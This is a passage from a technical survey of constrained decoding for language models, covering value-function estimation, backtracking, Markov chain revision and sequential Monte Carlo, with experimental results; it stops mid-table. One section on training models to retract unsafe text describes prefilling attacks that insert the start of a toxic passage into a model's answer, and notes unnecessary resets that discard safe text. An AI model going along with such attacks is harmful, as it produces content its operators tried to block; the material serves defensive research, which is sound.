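With several constraints, the decoder needs the probability that all of them will hold. Multiplying separate estimates of each constraint's probability is correct only if the constraints are independent given the prefix, meaning that once the text so far is fixed, meeting one makes the others neither more nor less likely.

It isn't enough for rules to be independent across complete drafts. Suppose the model chooses the languages of its opening and closing independently, with English and French equally likely each time. One rule requires a French closing, and another requires the opening and closing to be in different languages. Each rule holds in half of all drafts and both hold in a quarter, so the rules are independent before the model starts writing.

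| | French closing | Different languages | Product | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After an English opening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| After a French opening | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

After a French opening, the model can satisfy either rule but not both. The product is the same for both openings, so a decoder guided by it opens in French half the time, and none of those answers can be valid. This problem would not show up in the low correlations that Vasileva measured between constraints on finished answers.

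*Palette of Language Models* (2025) treats every pair of attributes as independent when mixing attributes such as positive sentiment and a child's tone, arguing that each comes from a separate neural network. But separate networks can still model related properties. *Controllable Image Generation with Composed Parallel Token Prediction* (2024) states the assumption more precisely, as the conditions being independent once the output is fixed. This is always true for yes-or-no rules on a complete answer, because the answer determines each verdict. It can fail for a partial output, because the verdicts may depend on the same unwritten text.

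Multiplying the values is safe in the local version of the running example because each rule concerns a different paragraph and earlier text doesn't affect later pass rates. It also does little harm when every value is close to 1. If 20 values are each 0.99, the joint value lies between 0.80 and 0.99 however the rules depend on each other, and the product is 0.82. If they are each 0.8, the joint value could be anything from 0 to 0.8.

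Training a single estimator on whether a draft meets every rule avoids the assumption but leaves few positive examples. Of 1,000 drafts in the running example, about 800 meet any given rule, but only 12 meet all 20.

### Learning the value function

Behavioral rules have no automaton to supply states, so systems usually learn to estimate the chance of finishing validly from examples. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) adds a classifier that reads a prefix and predicts whether the finished text will have an attribute such as formality. Every prefix of a training text serves as an example, with the label of the complete text. This allows some planning. In one line that needed ten syllables, the model had written seven and could have continued with "clear", but it wrote "pretty clear", which brought the line to ten.

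V* is the chance that the base model will finish validly from a given prefix, so Rohatgi and colleagues train the classifier on the base model's own completions. Labels from human texts would teach it how likely a human writer is to finish validly. They minimize the squared difference between the estimate at each prefix and the final verdict. With unlimited data and a flexible enough estimator, the estimate that minimizes this difference is V*.

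With limited data, an estimator can have a low average error and still be useless. In the running example, an estimator that always returned zero would be wrong about only 1.2% of drafts but would give no guidance. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that neither a small additive error nor a small average relative error on the base model's drafts is enough for any efficient algorithm to guarantee good samples. The estimate must be accurate on prefixes of valid answers, which are rare in the training data.

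Estimating V* from scratch for each request takes too much computation when valid answers are rare. At the start of the running example, estimating it with a standard error of 10% of its true value takes about 8,600 complete continuations, whereas redrawing would find a valid answer in about 87.

### How small errors add up

Even an estimate that is nearly right at every prefix can produce the wrong distribution over long answers. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, the model writes H letters, each a, b or c with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains no c. After h letters with no c, V* is (2/3)ᴴ⁻ʰ. Suppose the estimate is too high by a factor of 1 + ε whenever the latest letter is a, and correct otherwise.

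The decoder should choose a and b equally often, but it chooses a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε), which is 52.4% when ε is 0.1. In 1,000 letters, this raises the expected number of a's from 500 to 524, with a standard deviation of about 16. The expected excess grows in proportion to H but the standard deviation only in proportion to √H, so the total variation distance from the target grows in proportion to ε√H until it approaches its maximum of 1.

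| Letters written | Total variation distance when ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 |

If the decoder applies the exact rule at the last letter, every string remains valid, so the pass rate shows nothing wrong.

In Rohatgi and colleagues' other example, the model writes random bits, and a graded target favors ones so that each bit should be 1 with probability 0.73. The estimated value lags the true value by one step, so it is the same whether the next bit is 0 or 1. The decoder therefore writes ones half the time, just as the unguided model does, even though the estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value.

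Real estimators can develop such delays in training. Rohatgi and colleagues tested blocks of four or five bits in which the model chooses all but the last bit at random. The last bit is 1 if the number of ones before it in the block is odd and 0 otherwise, and the rule requires it to be 0. The final random bit therefore decides whether the block passes, but to predict the result at that point, the estimator must compute whether the count is odd, which neural networks learn slowly. One position later, the last bit shows the result directly. The networks learned the values at those later positions much sooner, and until they also learned the values at the final random bit, the guided decoder was in effect choosing that bit at random in every block. With ten blocks, random choices satisfy the rule in all of them once in 1,024 attempts.

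A judge model that can assess a finished sentence but not a partial one gives a similarly delayed signal. Guiding generation one sentence or paragraph at a time helps, because the system then chooses only after the evidence has appeared. The system can also respond to a late signal by erasing recent tokens at random, as the next section explains.

The errors do not accumulate if the estimate is self-consistent, meaning that its value at each prefix equals the average of its values one token later, as V* does. Such an estimate is the exact value function of a slightly different target, so the cancellation in the exactness proof still holds. For an estimate within a factor κ of V* everywhere, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance by √(2 ln κ) with self-consistency and by H√(2 ln κ) without it. The ratio of a trained copy's probabilities to the base model's automatically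 gives a self-consistent estimate, but a separately trained classifier generally doesn't.

### Calculating with an imitation of the model

Dang and colleagues train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model, instead of learning a value function for each rule. The Markov model generates each token from a hidden state that changes at random from step to step, and it has few enough states for exact calculation. They combine it with the constraint's automaton and run a backward pass to compute the probability, under the Markov model, of a valid ending. They train the Markov model only once, and after that each new rule needs only an automaton.

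On function calls in JSON, when the system generated two weighted outputs in parallel, this method raised accuracy from 68.2% with masking to 69.2%. With 16 outputs, it raised accuracy from 69.7% to 71.6%. The weighting, covered in a later section, corrects the remaining skew. The results for database queries are more informative because they include runs with a single output, which gets no such correction.

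| Weighted outputs | Masking | Masking within the token limit | Guidance by the imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 56.2% |
| 4 | 65.4% | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.1% |

*Correct database queries among the 500 that Dang and colleagues tested.*

With one output, guidance did slightly worse than masking, by 3.6 points on 500 queries, though this could be partly chance. The gap may also come partly from how the method combines the two models. It multiplies a power of the language model's token probability by a power of the imitation's constrained probability, so the weaker model influences word choice as well as supplying the estimated chance of success.

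Guided generation took 3.1 to 10.2 times as long per token as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the imitation. Training the imitation took about two to five GPU hours, including the time to generate two million samples. Because the automaton represents all the constraints together, the method does not assume they are independent. But its work at each step grows with the number of automaton states, so it would be infeasible for the automaton with 3.5 billion states that tracked 20 medicines.

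### Future validity in speculative decoding

Nie and colleagues study V*, which they call future validity, in speculative decoding, a widely used way to speed up generation. A small model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them together, accepting or replacing each one so that the output follows the large model's distribution. If the system masks invalid tokens, this procedure reproduces the skewed distribution that masking creates. Across 33 combinations of model and constraint, the measured distribution was within 0.007 of that prediction. Replacing the masked probabilities with p(a | u) × V*(ua) makes the same procedure sample from π.

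Nie and colleagues compared estimates of V* using a small artificial model and the 988 balanced bracket strings of up to 16 characters with at most three levels of nesting.

| Estimate of future validity | Distance from target | Extra model calls per token |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every permitted token (masking) | 0.418 | 0 |
| One step ahead, reusing old probabilities | 0.359 | 0 |
| One step ahead, with new probabilities | 0.290 | 1.4 |
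| Four random continuations per candidate | 0.047 | 43 |
| Eight random continuations per candidate | 0.018 | 86 |
| Exact table, computed in advance | 0.014 | 0 |

*Total variation distance. The remaining 0.014 for the exact table is sampling noise.*

Random continuations work well here because almost half of the model's continuations are valid. When valid continuations are rarer, the estimates must be much more accurate. Nie and colleagues show that if no estimate is off by more than δ and the permitted tokens have an average value of V̄, the distance at a single step is at most δ/(V̄ − δ). At the start of the running example, V̄ is about 0.0115, so guaranteeing a distance below 0.05 requires estimates accurate to within about 0.0005. Even on the bracket task, with 64 continuations per candidate, the bound was still above 1, the largest possible distance.

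Looking one step ahead can also increase the skew. On four small JSON formats, the version that reuses old probabilities cut the distance from 0.247 to 0.008 on one format but increased it on the other three, for example from 0.843 to 0.880. It assumes that adding a token barely changes what the model would write next, which is wrong when that token determines the rest of the answer.

A learned estimate, trained on exact values from three of these formats and tested on the fourth, reduced the average distance to 0.326, compared with 0.565 for one-step lookahead. In a test with the language model Qwen3-8B on eight new formats, a similar estimate improved slightly on masking, from 0.547 to 0.525.

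Masking was furthest from the target when Qwen3-8B wrote the bracket strings, at a distance of 0.99995, but a user who wanted brackets would still prefer its skewed output. The model almost never writes a valid string of brackets without help, so the target puts nearly all its probability on stopping immediately, and a faithful sampler would return an empty string almost every time. When the base model gives almost no probability to useful valid answers, a better prompt or further training is more useful than a better estimate of V*.

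Nie and colleagues also tried the correction in a working speculative decoder with Qwen3-8B and six JSON formats. Ordinary masked generation produced 33.8 tokens per second, and speculative decoding with masking produced 87.1. Running the model one step ahead for the four most likely candidates reduced that to 60.9, while reusing old probabilities reduced it only to 84.7. The trial measured speed and whether the output was well formed, but not how close the outputs came to the target distribution.

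## Backtracking when a partial output goes wrong

Guiding each token doesn't let the decoder undo a choice, even when the next few words show it was a mistake. Better estimates reduce this weakness but don't remove it. Backtracking lets the decoder erase recent tokens and generate again from an earlier point.

The number of tokens the system erases greatly affects how much computation it needs. In the local version of the running example, suppose the system erases the failed paragraph and a fixed number of valid paragraphs before it, then continues sampling.

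| Erased after each failure | Average paragraph draws | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The failed paragraph | 25 | 1,250 |
| That paragraph and the one before it | 33 | 1,640 |
| That paragraph and the four before it | 115 | 5,760 |
| The whole draft | 429 | 21,400 |

Each draw adds a valid paragraph with probability 0.8 and otherwise erases m earlier ones, so average progress per draw is 0.8 − 0.2m, which is zero at m = 4. Erasing more paragraphs only slows progress here, because earlier paragraphs don't affect later ones. It helps when the cause of a failure lies well before the place where the checker detects it.

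### Erasing a fixed number of tokens

Botta and colleagues tested a decoder that samples one token at a time, with a checker that examines the text after each one. If the check fails, the decoder erases the last B tokens and regenerates B tokens greedily, always taking the most probable token. It then returns to normal sampling. A quota limits the number of erasures, and once it runs out the decoder ignores the checker, so the output can still be invalid.

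The main test used a small model trained on 32-character strings of balanced round and square brackets. Botta and colleagues collected prefixes after which the model had written a wrong bracket. From those prefixes, ordinary sampling completed 33.1% of strings correctly. One forced erasure raised this to 36.6% with B = 1, 59.1% with B = 4 and 79.0% with B = 8. The erased characters had broken no rule, but they had made the prefix unfamiliar to the model, which then made mistakes.

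A checker trained on fewer than 900 labeled strings kept most of this gain. It was a single linear layer that read the model's internal activations. With up to four erasures of six characters each, 92.1% of completions were correct, compared with 60.4% when only one erasure was allowed.

The improvement was smaller on prompts not chosen for their difficulty. On 10,000 new prompts with an unusual mix of brackets, errors fell from 240 to 179. When the decoder resampled the erased positions instead of filling them greedily, it made 246 errors, so backtracking alone did not help. The decoder had used up its quota in all 225 of the remaining mistakes analyzed. A token mask would have prevented nearly all of these errors, since at most one closing bracket is valid at any position. The experiment is more informative about rules that have no such mask.

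In the second test, CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter programming model, had to write test cases for a function that appends an item to a list. The score was the share of the 800 requested test cases that were distinct and correct.

| Method | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary sampling | 66.0% | 38,231 |
| Backtracking with a trained checker | 71.4% | 39,443 |
| Best of two candidates per block | 68.4% | 39,364 |
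| Best of eight candidates per block | 55.9% | 122,933 |

Backtracking used only about 3% more tokens than ordinary sampling. The gain of 5.4 points could be due to chance, because the standard errors were 1.1 and 4.2 points. The evidence of a gain is better for prompts with misleading function names, such as "add" for the function that appends, where backtracking scored 71.0% and ordinary sampling 60.6%.

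Replacing the trained checker with a perfect rule-based one raised the score only slightly, to 71.9%, so the remaining errors came mostly from the model. Erasing only clear mistakes also helped, since the score fell to 67.6% when the decoder erased text that the checker rated below 0.5 instead of below 0.1.

### Why the fixed rule is not faithful

Greedy regeneration always produces the same wording from a given prefix. If the model gives one valid phrase probability 0.6 and another 0.4, the second phrase never appears in the regenerated text.

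Sampling those positions again would remove this skew but leave another, because the decoder keeps everything before the erased tokens, however unlikely the model was to reach a valid ending from there. With B = 1, an ideal prefix checker and no quota, the decoder would redraw each token until it passed, which gives the same distribution as masking. If every failure erased the whole draft, the rule would become rejection sampling, which is exact. A fixed B between these extremes generally gives neither distribution.

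In the earlier example with clinical and chatty openings, erasing only failed paragraphs never changes the opening, so chatty answers remain far too common. Botta and colleagues found that backtracking preserved variety on the bracket task, with about 5.5 different completions in ten samples, compared with 5.5 to 5.8 from ordinary sampling, but counting different completions does not test whether they appear in the right proportions.

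### Models trained to retract text

Another approach is to train the model to emit a special token when its text has gone wrong. This changes the weights, but the correction happens during generation, without a separate checker.

*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reset token. When the model emits it, the serving software shows the user only the text that follows. The earlier text stays in the model's context, where it can help the model avoid repeating the problem. Each training example contains the start of an unsafe answer, then a reset token and a safe answer, and the model isn't trained to write the unsafe part. A second stage of training rewards useful resets and penalizes those that abandon a safe answer for an unsafe one.

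Models with a reset token gave fewer unsafe answers to 1,033 harmful prompts than models with the same training data but no such token. The share of unsafe answers fell from 5.2% to 1.5% for Llama-3-8B and from 10.8% to 6.1% for Gemma-2-2B. Scores on a general helpfulness test rose from 6.68 to 7.12 for Llama and fell from 5.20 to 4.96 for Gemma. The Llama model reset on half of the harmful prompts, although the comparison model gave unsafe answers to only 5.2% of them, so many resets probably discarded safe text. On these prompts, resetting delayed the first useful token by about a second and cut throughput by about 12%. The models almost never reset on ordinary requests.

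Discarding a long answer because of one offensive sentence is wasteful. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains models to replace only the offending span. The model emits a backtrack token, copies the span to be removed, emits a replacement token, writes a safe version and then continues the answer.

The main test was a prefilling attack, in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer, including the beginning of a toxic passage. On 100 such examples, Gemma2 9B continued harmfully 52% of the time after standard instruction training, 45% with resetting and 9% with BSAFE. Sel and colleagues built these examples in the same style as the training data. On 300 examples from an outside benchmark, the rate fell from 61.0% to 5.7%. The attackers could not block the special tokens, which is realistic for a hosted service but not for a model whose weights are public.

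BSAFE hardly changed mathematics scores (66.4% before and 66.6% after on one test), but a later comparison found that it made chat answers worse. In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) had a stronger model judge chat answers, and it chose a standard model's answers over BSAFE's 71.8% of the time. They attribute the loss to the generic, low-quality answers used in BSAFE training.

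They made their own data by inserting harmful passages into good answers from the model being trained, so the correct continuation is already known and matches the model's usual writing. With this data, answer quality was nearly even, at 49.4% against 50.6%.

The 2026 method also shortens the correction. The model outputs the type of violation and a token that gives the number of tokens to delete, and the serving software removes them from the displayed text. This takes about 73 fewer tokens per corrected response than BSAFE's copying and replacing. A service that streams text must hold back at least as many tokens as a retraction might cover, or the user will already have read the harmful passage by the time it is removed.

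Reinforcement learning then trains the model on its own mistakes. A critic model reads each complete answer and assigns one of five outcomes:

- Safe answer with no retraction: +1.
- Justified retraction followed by a safe and useful continuation: +1.
- Justified retraction followed by a poor or unsafe continuation: −0.2.
- Unnecessary retraction: −0.5.
- Violation with no retraction: −1.

| Training of Llama 3 8B | Harmful requests | Harmful text inserted mid-answer |
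|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction training | 27% | 81% |
| Reinforcement learning without retraction | 25% | 61% |
| Supervised examples of retraction | 16% | 5% |
| Those examples plus reinforcement learning | 1% | 3% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded, from the tests of Sel and colleagues.*

Scores for general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed within half a percentage point of the standard model's. The critic also did not have to be very accurate. When a critic with 82% accuracy replaced one with about 98%, the success rate of harmful requests rose only from 1–2% to 2–4%.

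Most of the safety gain came from the ability to retract. When Sel and colleagues blocked the retraction tokens in one trained model, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 18%, not far below the 24% for standard training. The rewards may partly explain this. A violation that the model successfully retracts earns as much as an answer that was safe throughout, so training does little to discourage the initial violation.

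### Several policies in one trained model

The model uses the same reset token for every policy. Zhang and colleagues built the training data with a single general safety classifier, and the token doesn't indicate which rule the text broke. An operator can make resets more or less likely overall by adjusting the token's score. A small reduction recovered most of the lost speed with similar safety, but a large one doubled the rate of unsafe answers.

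BSAFE and its 2026 successor use separate tokens for separate policies, so an operator can adjust each policy without retraining. For example, a medical researcher could switch off the policy against giving medical information and keep the one against racist language. This control is approximate, because changing one token's probability changes the probabilities of the others. It is also limited to the policies in the training data, so a user's new formatting rule would need another method.

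Sel and colleagues tested ten policies separately, using attacks that inserted harmful text partway through an answer. The Llama 3 3B model stopped between 92% and 98% of attacks, depending on the policy. If one answer faced an attack of each kind and the outcomes were independent, the model would stop all ten about 61% of the time.

None of these trained methods is designed to be faithful to the original model's distribution, π. Training moves the model away from π, and the published tests measure safety and quality but not the size of that shift.

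### A random walk that can move backward

VGB, an algorithm by Rohatgi and colleagues, backtracks randomly in a way that preserves the target distribution. It needs the model's token probabilities and an estimate V̂ of the value function, but it doesn't require retraining. It adapts a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised in 1989 for sampling the solutions of counting problems.

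The possible prefixes form a tree, with the empty prefix at the root and finished answers at the tips. VGB walks on this tree. Each step, it stays at the current prefix u with probability 1/2. Otherwise it moves either to a longer prefix ua or back by one token, with probabilities proportional to these weights:

forward to ua: p(a | u) × V̂(ua)

back by one token: V̂(u)

The forward weights are the same as in ordinary guided decoding. At the empty prefix the walk can only go forward or stay, and at a finished answer it can only go back or stay.

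Suppose V̂(u) is 0.2, and two possible next tokens each have probability 0.5. If their values are 0.3 and 0.1, the forward weights add up to 0.2, so when the walk moves, it is equally likely to go forward or back. If both values are instead 0.02, the forward weights add up to 0.02, and 91% of moves go back. A value far below what the previous estimate implied is evidence that the text has gone wrong, and the walk usually backtracks.

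### Why wrong estimates need not skew the output

The proof starts by multiplying every weight at prefix u by p(u), the probability that an answer begins with u. The proportions stay the same, but the forward weight becomes p(ua)V̂(ua) and the backward weight becomes p(u)V̂(u). The link between each prefix v and the prefix one token shorter now has the same weight, p(v)V̂(v), in both directions.

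In the long run, such walks are known to visit each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A finished answer y has only one link, with weight p(y)V̂(y). If the system replaces the estimate for finished answers with the true verdict, that weight is p(y) for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The walk therefore visits finished answers in the proportions given by π. Errors in V̂ at unfinished prefixes change how much time the walk spends at those prefixes, but not the proportions among finished answers.

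This requires a nonzero estimate at every prefix that can still lead to a valid answer, because the walk can't pass through a prefix whose estimate is zero. It also requires an exact final check, since any error in the check carries over to the output. If a judge model's verdict defines the rule, the check is exact by definition, provided the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text.

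VGB is well suited to long lists of constraints because it tolerates the usual shortcut of multiplying separate estimates. In the earlier example with English and French, the product of the two values was 0.25 after either opening, so a decoder guided by it opened in French half the time and got stuck. VGB's exact final check gives zero weight to every closing after a French opening, so the walk can only move back to the start. After an English opening, it moves forward to the valid ending two-thirds of the time.

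### How many steps the walk needs

Let H be the number of units in an answer, which may be tokens or paragraphs. If the estimates were exact, the forward weights at each prefix would add up to V*(u), the same as the backward weight. The walk would then move forward a quarter of the time, move back a quarter of the time and stay in place the other half. Because this walk has no overall direction, it takes an average of H² moves to go from the start to its first finished answer, whereas a decoder that only goes forward takes H.

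The walk also spends little time at finished answers. With exact estimates, the links at each of the H levels have a total weight of Z. Each link counts toward the points at both its ends, so the points' weights sum to 2HZ. Finished answers account for Z of that, so in the long run the walk spends 1/(2H) of its time at them.

Rohatgi and colleagues extend these results to imperfect estimates. They assume that the final check is exact and that the estimate at every unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true value. After about H²(1 + ε)⁴ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, the walk is at a finished answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). If it is at an unfinished prefix, the system starts again. Conditional on the walk being at a finished answer, the answer's distribution is within any chosen total variation distance δ of π, and a smaller δ multiplies the number of steps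 by only a factor of log(1/δ).

If the estimates are wrong by up to a factor of two, the bound is 16 times larger than with exact estimates, but the accuracy guarantee is just as good. In ordinary guided decoding, errors of that size can make the guidance useless.

Repeating the walk until it ends on a finished answer takes about H³ steps in total. Making the walk more likely to stay at finished answers reduces this to about H². The table gives approximate token counts for the local version of the running example when the estimates are exact. Each repeated walk takes 2H² steps, and each forward move takes 1.25 paragraph draws.

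| Method | 20 paragraphs | 50 paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Guided decoding | 1,250 | 3,125 |
| VGB, stopping at the first finished answer | 13,000 | 80,000 |
| VGB, repeated walks of fixed length | 500,000 | 7.8 million |
| Redrawing complete drafts | 87,000 | 175 million |

Even redrawing complete drafts takes fewer tokens than the repeated walks with 20 constraints, but it takes over 20 times as many with 50. With exact estimates, VGB has nothing to correct, so the difference between the first row and the next two is the overhead of protecting against errors.

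Learned estimates are unlikely to be accurate at every prefix. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a second result that requires only small average relative errors over prefixes drawn from the target distribution, without an exact final check. The guarantee is much weaker, because the step bound grows as H⁵ and VGB is guaranteed only to keep most valid answers from being too rare. With 20 paragraphs and average errors of 10%, even if the worst tenth of answers are excluded, one of the rest could appear about 11,600 times less often than it should. The theorem may be pessimistic, but it gives little assurance about any particular output.

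### What VGB achieved in tests

In most of their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues trained the value estimates on completions from the base model. In an artificial task that forbade one of three letters, VGB's outputs were closer to the target than those of guided decoding, and its advantage grew with string length. In the task where the estimator was slow to learn the value of the final random bit, VGB also found a valid answer faster, because it could go back once the next bit revealed the mistake.

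The results with language models are more modest. Rohatgi and colleagues had a small Qwen model write test cases for a list function, then compared 1,000 valid outputs from each method with the target. VGB reduced the error in the length distribution by about a quarter, from 92.2 to 69.8. The mix of data types and the share of distinct outputs were about the same for both methods.

Another test, which used no trained estimator, required the model to write a 32-token sentence without the letter "e". The estimate at each permitted prefix was αⁿ, where n is the number of tokens left and α is a constant between 0 and 1. A move goes back with probability α/(α + S), where S is the total probability the model gives to permitted next tokens. If α is 0.8, half of all moves go back when S is also 0.8, and 94% do when S is 0.05. In the second case, nearly all the probability is on tokens containing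 "e", and masking would force an improbable word. Across a broad range of α, a judge model rated VGB's sentences as more coherent than those from masking, and a larger language model gave them higher probabilities.

These improvements mostly required more computation. The experiments also stopped each walk at the first finished answer, which saves time but gives up the guarantee. A walk with imperfect estimates tends to reach some valid answers sooner than others, so the first one it reaches need not be distributed according to π. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this bias but leave its size an open question.

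### Revising a finished answer from a random point

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues start with a complete valid answer and revise it repeatedly. Their constraints are grammars, so masking can supply the first answer. Each step picks a random position in the current answer w, keeps the text before it and regenerates the rest with masking. The new answer w′ replaces the old one with probability

min(1, [p(w′) × r(w | w′)] / [p(w) × r(w′ | w)]),

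where r(w′ | w) is the probability of proposing w′ when the current answer is w. Otherwise the old answer stays. This is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard form of Markov chain Monte Carlo, which samples by making a long series of small random changes. The formula uses only the ratio of two base probabilities, so the unknown acceptance rate Z cancels out.

The calculation is simplest when every revision starts from the beginning. Masking produces an answer with probability p(w) divided by its product of surviving masses, so the acceptance probability is the new answer's product divided by the old one's, capped at 1. In the five-bit example, the product is 1/16 for 00000 and 1 for every string starting with 1. The sampler therefore always accepts a proposed move from 00000 to one of those strings, and accepts the reverse move with probability 1/16.

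| Revision steps | Probability of 00000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (masking) | 50.0% |
| 1 | 26.6% |
| 2 | 15.6% |
| 5 | 6.9% |
| 10 | 5.9% |
| Target | 5.9% |

Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues prove that every output satisfies the grammar and that the total variation distance from π never increases from one step to the next and converges to zero. The proof requires some chance of restarting from the beginning at each step, and it gives no rate of convergence. If masking produces the answers that hold most of π's probability only once in a thousand attempts, the chain will need on the order of a thousand steps to reach them.

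The experiments compared three ways of choosing where to restart. One picks a position uniformly at random, one favors positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, and one always restarts from the beginning. After ten steps on grammar benchmarks with Llama-3.1-8B, the measured KL divergence was lower than with masking by average factors of 2.1, 2.4 and 5.1 respectively. These factors are rough because the calculation covers only outputs that appeared in the experiments. ASAp, the method that learns from blocked probability, did worse than all three after the same number of steps.

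Restarting from the beginning did best even though it reuses none of the current answer. A partial revision can keep an opening that masking chose too often, and the chain may take many steps to replace it. Because restart proposals don't depend on the current answer, a system can also generate all ten in parallel and then apply the acceptance rule in order. This uses 11 times as many tokens as masking but about the same number of sequential steps.

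The chain also produced better starting inputs for fuzzing than masking did. The fuzzer reached 28.3% of the branches in the database program SQLite when it started from 100 masked outputs, and 33.7% when it started from outputs revised for ten steps by restarting at uncertain positions. Five steps gave about four fifths of that gain. Fewer than 1% of unguided drafts satisfied the grammar, so getting 100 valid outputs by redrawing would have taken more than 10,000 drafts. Restarting from the beginning was the most faithful variant, with the lowest divergence, but it reached slightly fewer branches than the other two.

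The same idea can work when a checker judges only complete answers. If every answer has 20 paragraphs, the system can pick a paragraph at random and redraw everything from there to the end without guidance. It then keeps the new answer if it passes and the old one if it fails. The probabilities in the acceptance formula cancel, so this rule preserves π exactly. In the local version of the running example, about 20% of such revisions pass, compared with 1.2% of new drafts.

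The chain must still start from a valid answer, and finding one by redrawing takes about 87 drafts. That first answer already follows π, so revising it only helps produce more answers to the same prompt. Each of these also follows π, but successive answers often share their opening paragraphs. Getting varied outputs therefore requires running the chain for several steps between saved answers.

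## Growing several weighted outputs in parallel

Backtracking repairs one text at a time, and every repair adds sequential steps. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) instead grows N partial outputs, called particles, in parallel and gives each an importance weight. From time to time, it drops particles with low weights and continues from several copies of those with high weights. Engineers use the same method, called particle filtering, to estimate a robot's position.

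### Weighting finished outputs

SMC extends a simpler method, importance sampling, which weighs only finished outputs. The system draws several answers from a proposal q that is easy to sample, gives each one the weight

w(y) = p(y) × c₁(y) × … × cₖ(y) / q(y),

and returns one of them with probability proportional to its weight. An answer that q produces too often gets a correspondingly low weight. If the proposal is token masking, the weight of a valid answer is its product of surviving masses, which the decoder has already computed.

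In the five-bit example, masking returns 00000 half the time. That string has a weight of 1/16, while every string starting with 1 has a weight of 1. Choosing between two masked strings in proportion to their weights lowers the share of 00000 from 50% to 27.9%. With four strings it falls to 12.9%, and with ten to 7.2%, compared with a target of 5.9%. Some skew remains with any finite number of strings, because occasionally every string in the batch is 00000.

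Importance sampling completes every output before using the weights, so it wastes most of its computation when few outputs are good. As Loula and colleagues note, the number of outputs needed to approximate π well grows exponentially with KL(π‖q). When the proposal q is the base model, importance sampling is no improvement on redrawing complete drafts.

### One round with four particles

SMC updates the weights while the outputs are still growing. Each round has four steps:

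1. Extend every unfinished particle by one unit, such as a token, a line of code or a paragraph.
2. Multiply each weight by the correction for the new unit.
3. Compute the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw². It equals N when all weights are equal and 1 when a single particle has all the weight.
4. If the effective sample size is below a threshold, draw N new particles from the current ones with probabilities proportional to their weights, and give each new particle the average weight.

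Suppose four particles each start with a weight of 1, and the model extends each by one sentence. A token mask restricts the vocabulary, and a judge model checks whether the sentence names a private person. A sentence's surviving mass is the product of its tokens' surviving masses.

| Particle | Surviving mass | Judge | New weight | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | pass | 0.9 | 3 |
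| B | 0.2 | pass | 0.2 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.1 | pass | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.7 | fail | 0 | 0 |

The weights sum to 1.2 and their squares to 0.86, so the effective sample size is 1.2²/0.86, or about 1.7. By default, the software behind *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (McCurdy, Vigly and colleagues, 2026) copies particles when the effective sample size falls below half of N. Half of N is 2 here, so it would copy them. Loula and colleagues suggest a threshold of a third of N, or 1.33, at which the system would continue without copying.

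After copying, each of the four new particles has a weight of 0.3. On average, three of them are copies of particle A, which had a weight of 0.9, so A's expected total weight is unchanged. But the draw is random, so all four are copies of A 32% of the time, and B has no copies 48% of the time.

When all the particles have finished, the system returns one with probability proportional to its weight. The average final weight is an unbiased estimate of the acceptance rate Z, so an operator can use it to detect when a list of rules has become nearly impossible to satisfy.

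### Eight particles in the running example

In the running example, each round can add one 50-token paragraph to each of eight particles. Suppose the base model writes the paragraphs, a particle's weight drops to zero if it fails a check, and the system copies from the particles with nonzero weight after every paragraph.

| | Local version | Global version |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | 8,000 | 8,000 |
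| Sequential steps | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Checker calls | 160 | 160 |
| Chance of a valid answer | 99.995% | 8.9% |

In the local version, the run fails only if all eight particles fail on the same paragraph. Every output follows π exactly, because a paragraph's chance of passing does not depend on the text before it. Redrawing failed paragraphs one at a time would do the same with only 1,250 tokens, so the extra particles add little here.

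Particles are more useful when early text affects later success. In the earlier example with clinical and chatty openings, redrawing paragraphs returned chatty answers half the time, although fewer than 1% of answers under π are chatty. With particles, clinical texts pass more often and so get copied more. Eight particles reduce the chatty share to roughly a quarter. The share stays well above the target because chatty texts sometimes fill all eight places by chance in the first few rounds, leaving no clinical text to copy. This rarely happens with several times as many particles.

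In the global version, all eight particles have the same weight until the last paragraph, so there is no basis for copying or dropping any of them. SMC is then just rejection sampling in batches of eight. It takes about 11 batches, or 90,000 tokens, to get a valid answer.

### Cheap checks in the proposal, costly checks in the weights

Loula and colleagues, who express constraints as scores, sort them by how long they take to check. Checks that can test the whole vocabulary quickly, such as a grammar, go into the proposal as a token mask. Checks that take longer, such as running code, examine only the particles and change their weights. If Φ(u) is the product of the slower scores for prefix u, adding token a changes the weight to

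new weight = old weight × surviving mass × Φ(ua) / Φ(u).

Because of this division, the intermediate scores can be rough. They cancel over a complete answer, leaving only the final score, so a misleading early score makes the search less efficient but doesn't change its target. The exception is a score of zero, which permanently rules out a prefix, so a checker must not give zero to any prefix that could still lead to a valid answer.

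The experiments used ten particles and four tasks. For goal inference, in which the model writes a planning agent's goal in formal notation, the slower check simulated a known plan and compared the result with the goal. For data science, it ran the partial program on a test case. For molecules, it tested whether the partial formula was chemically valid, and for database queries, it checked that each column belonged to the right table.

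| Method | Goal inference | Molecules | Data science | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 6.3% | 0.13 | 21.3% | 53.1% |
| Grammar mask | 8.6% | 0.19 | – | 55.9% |
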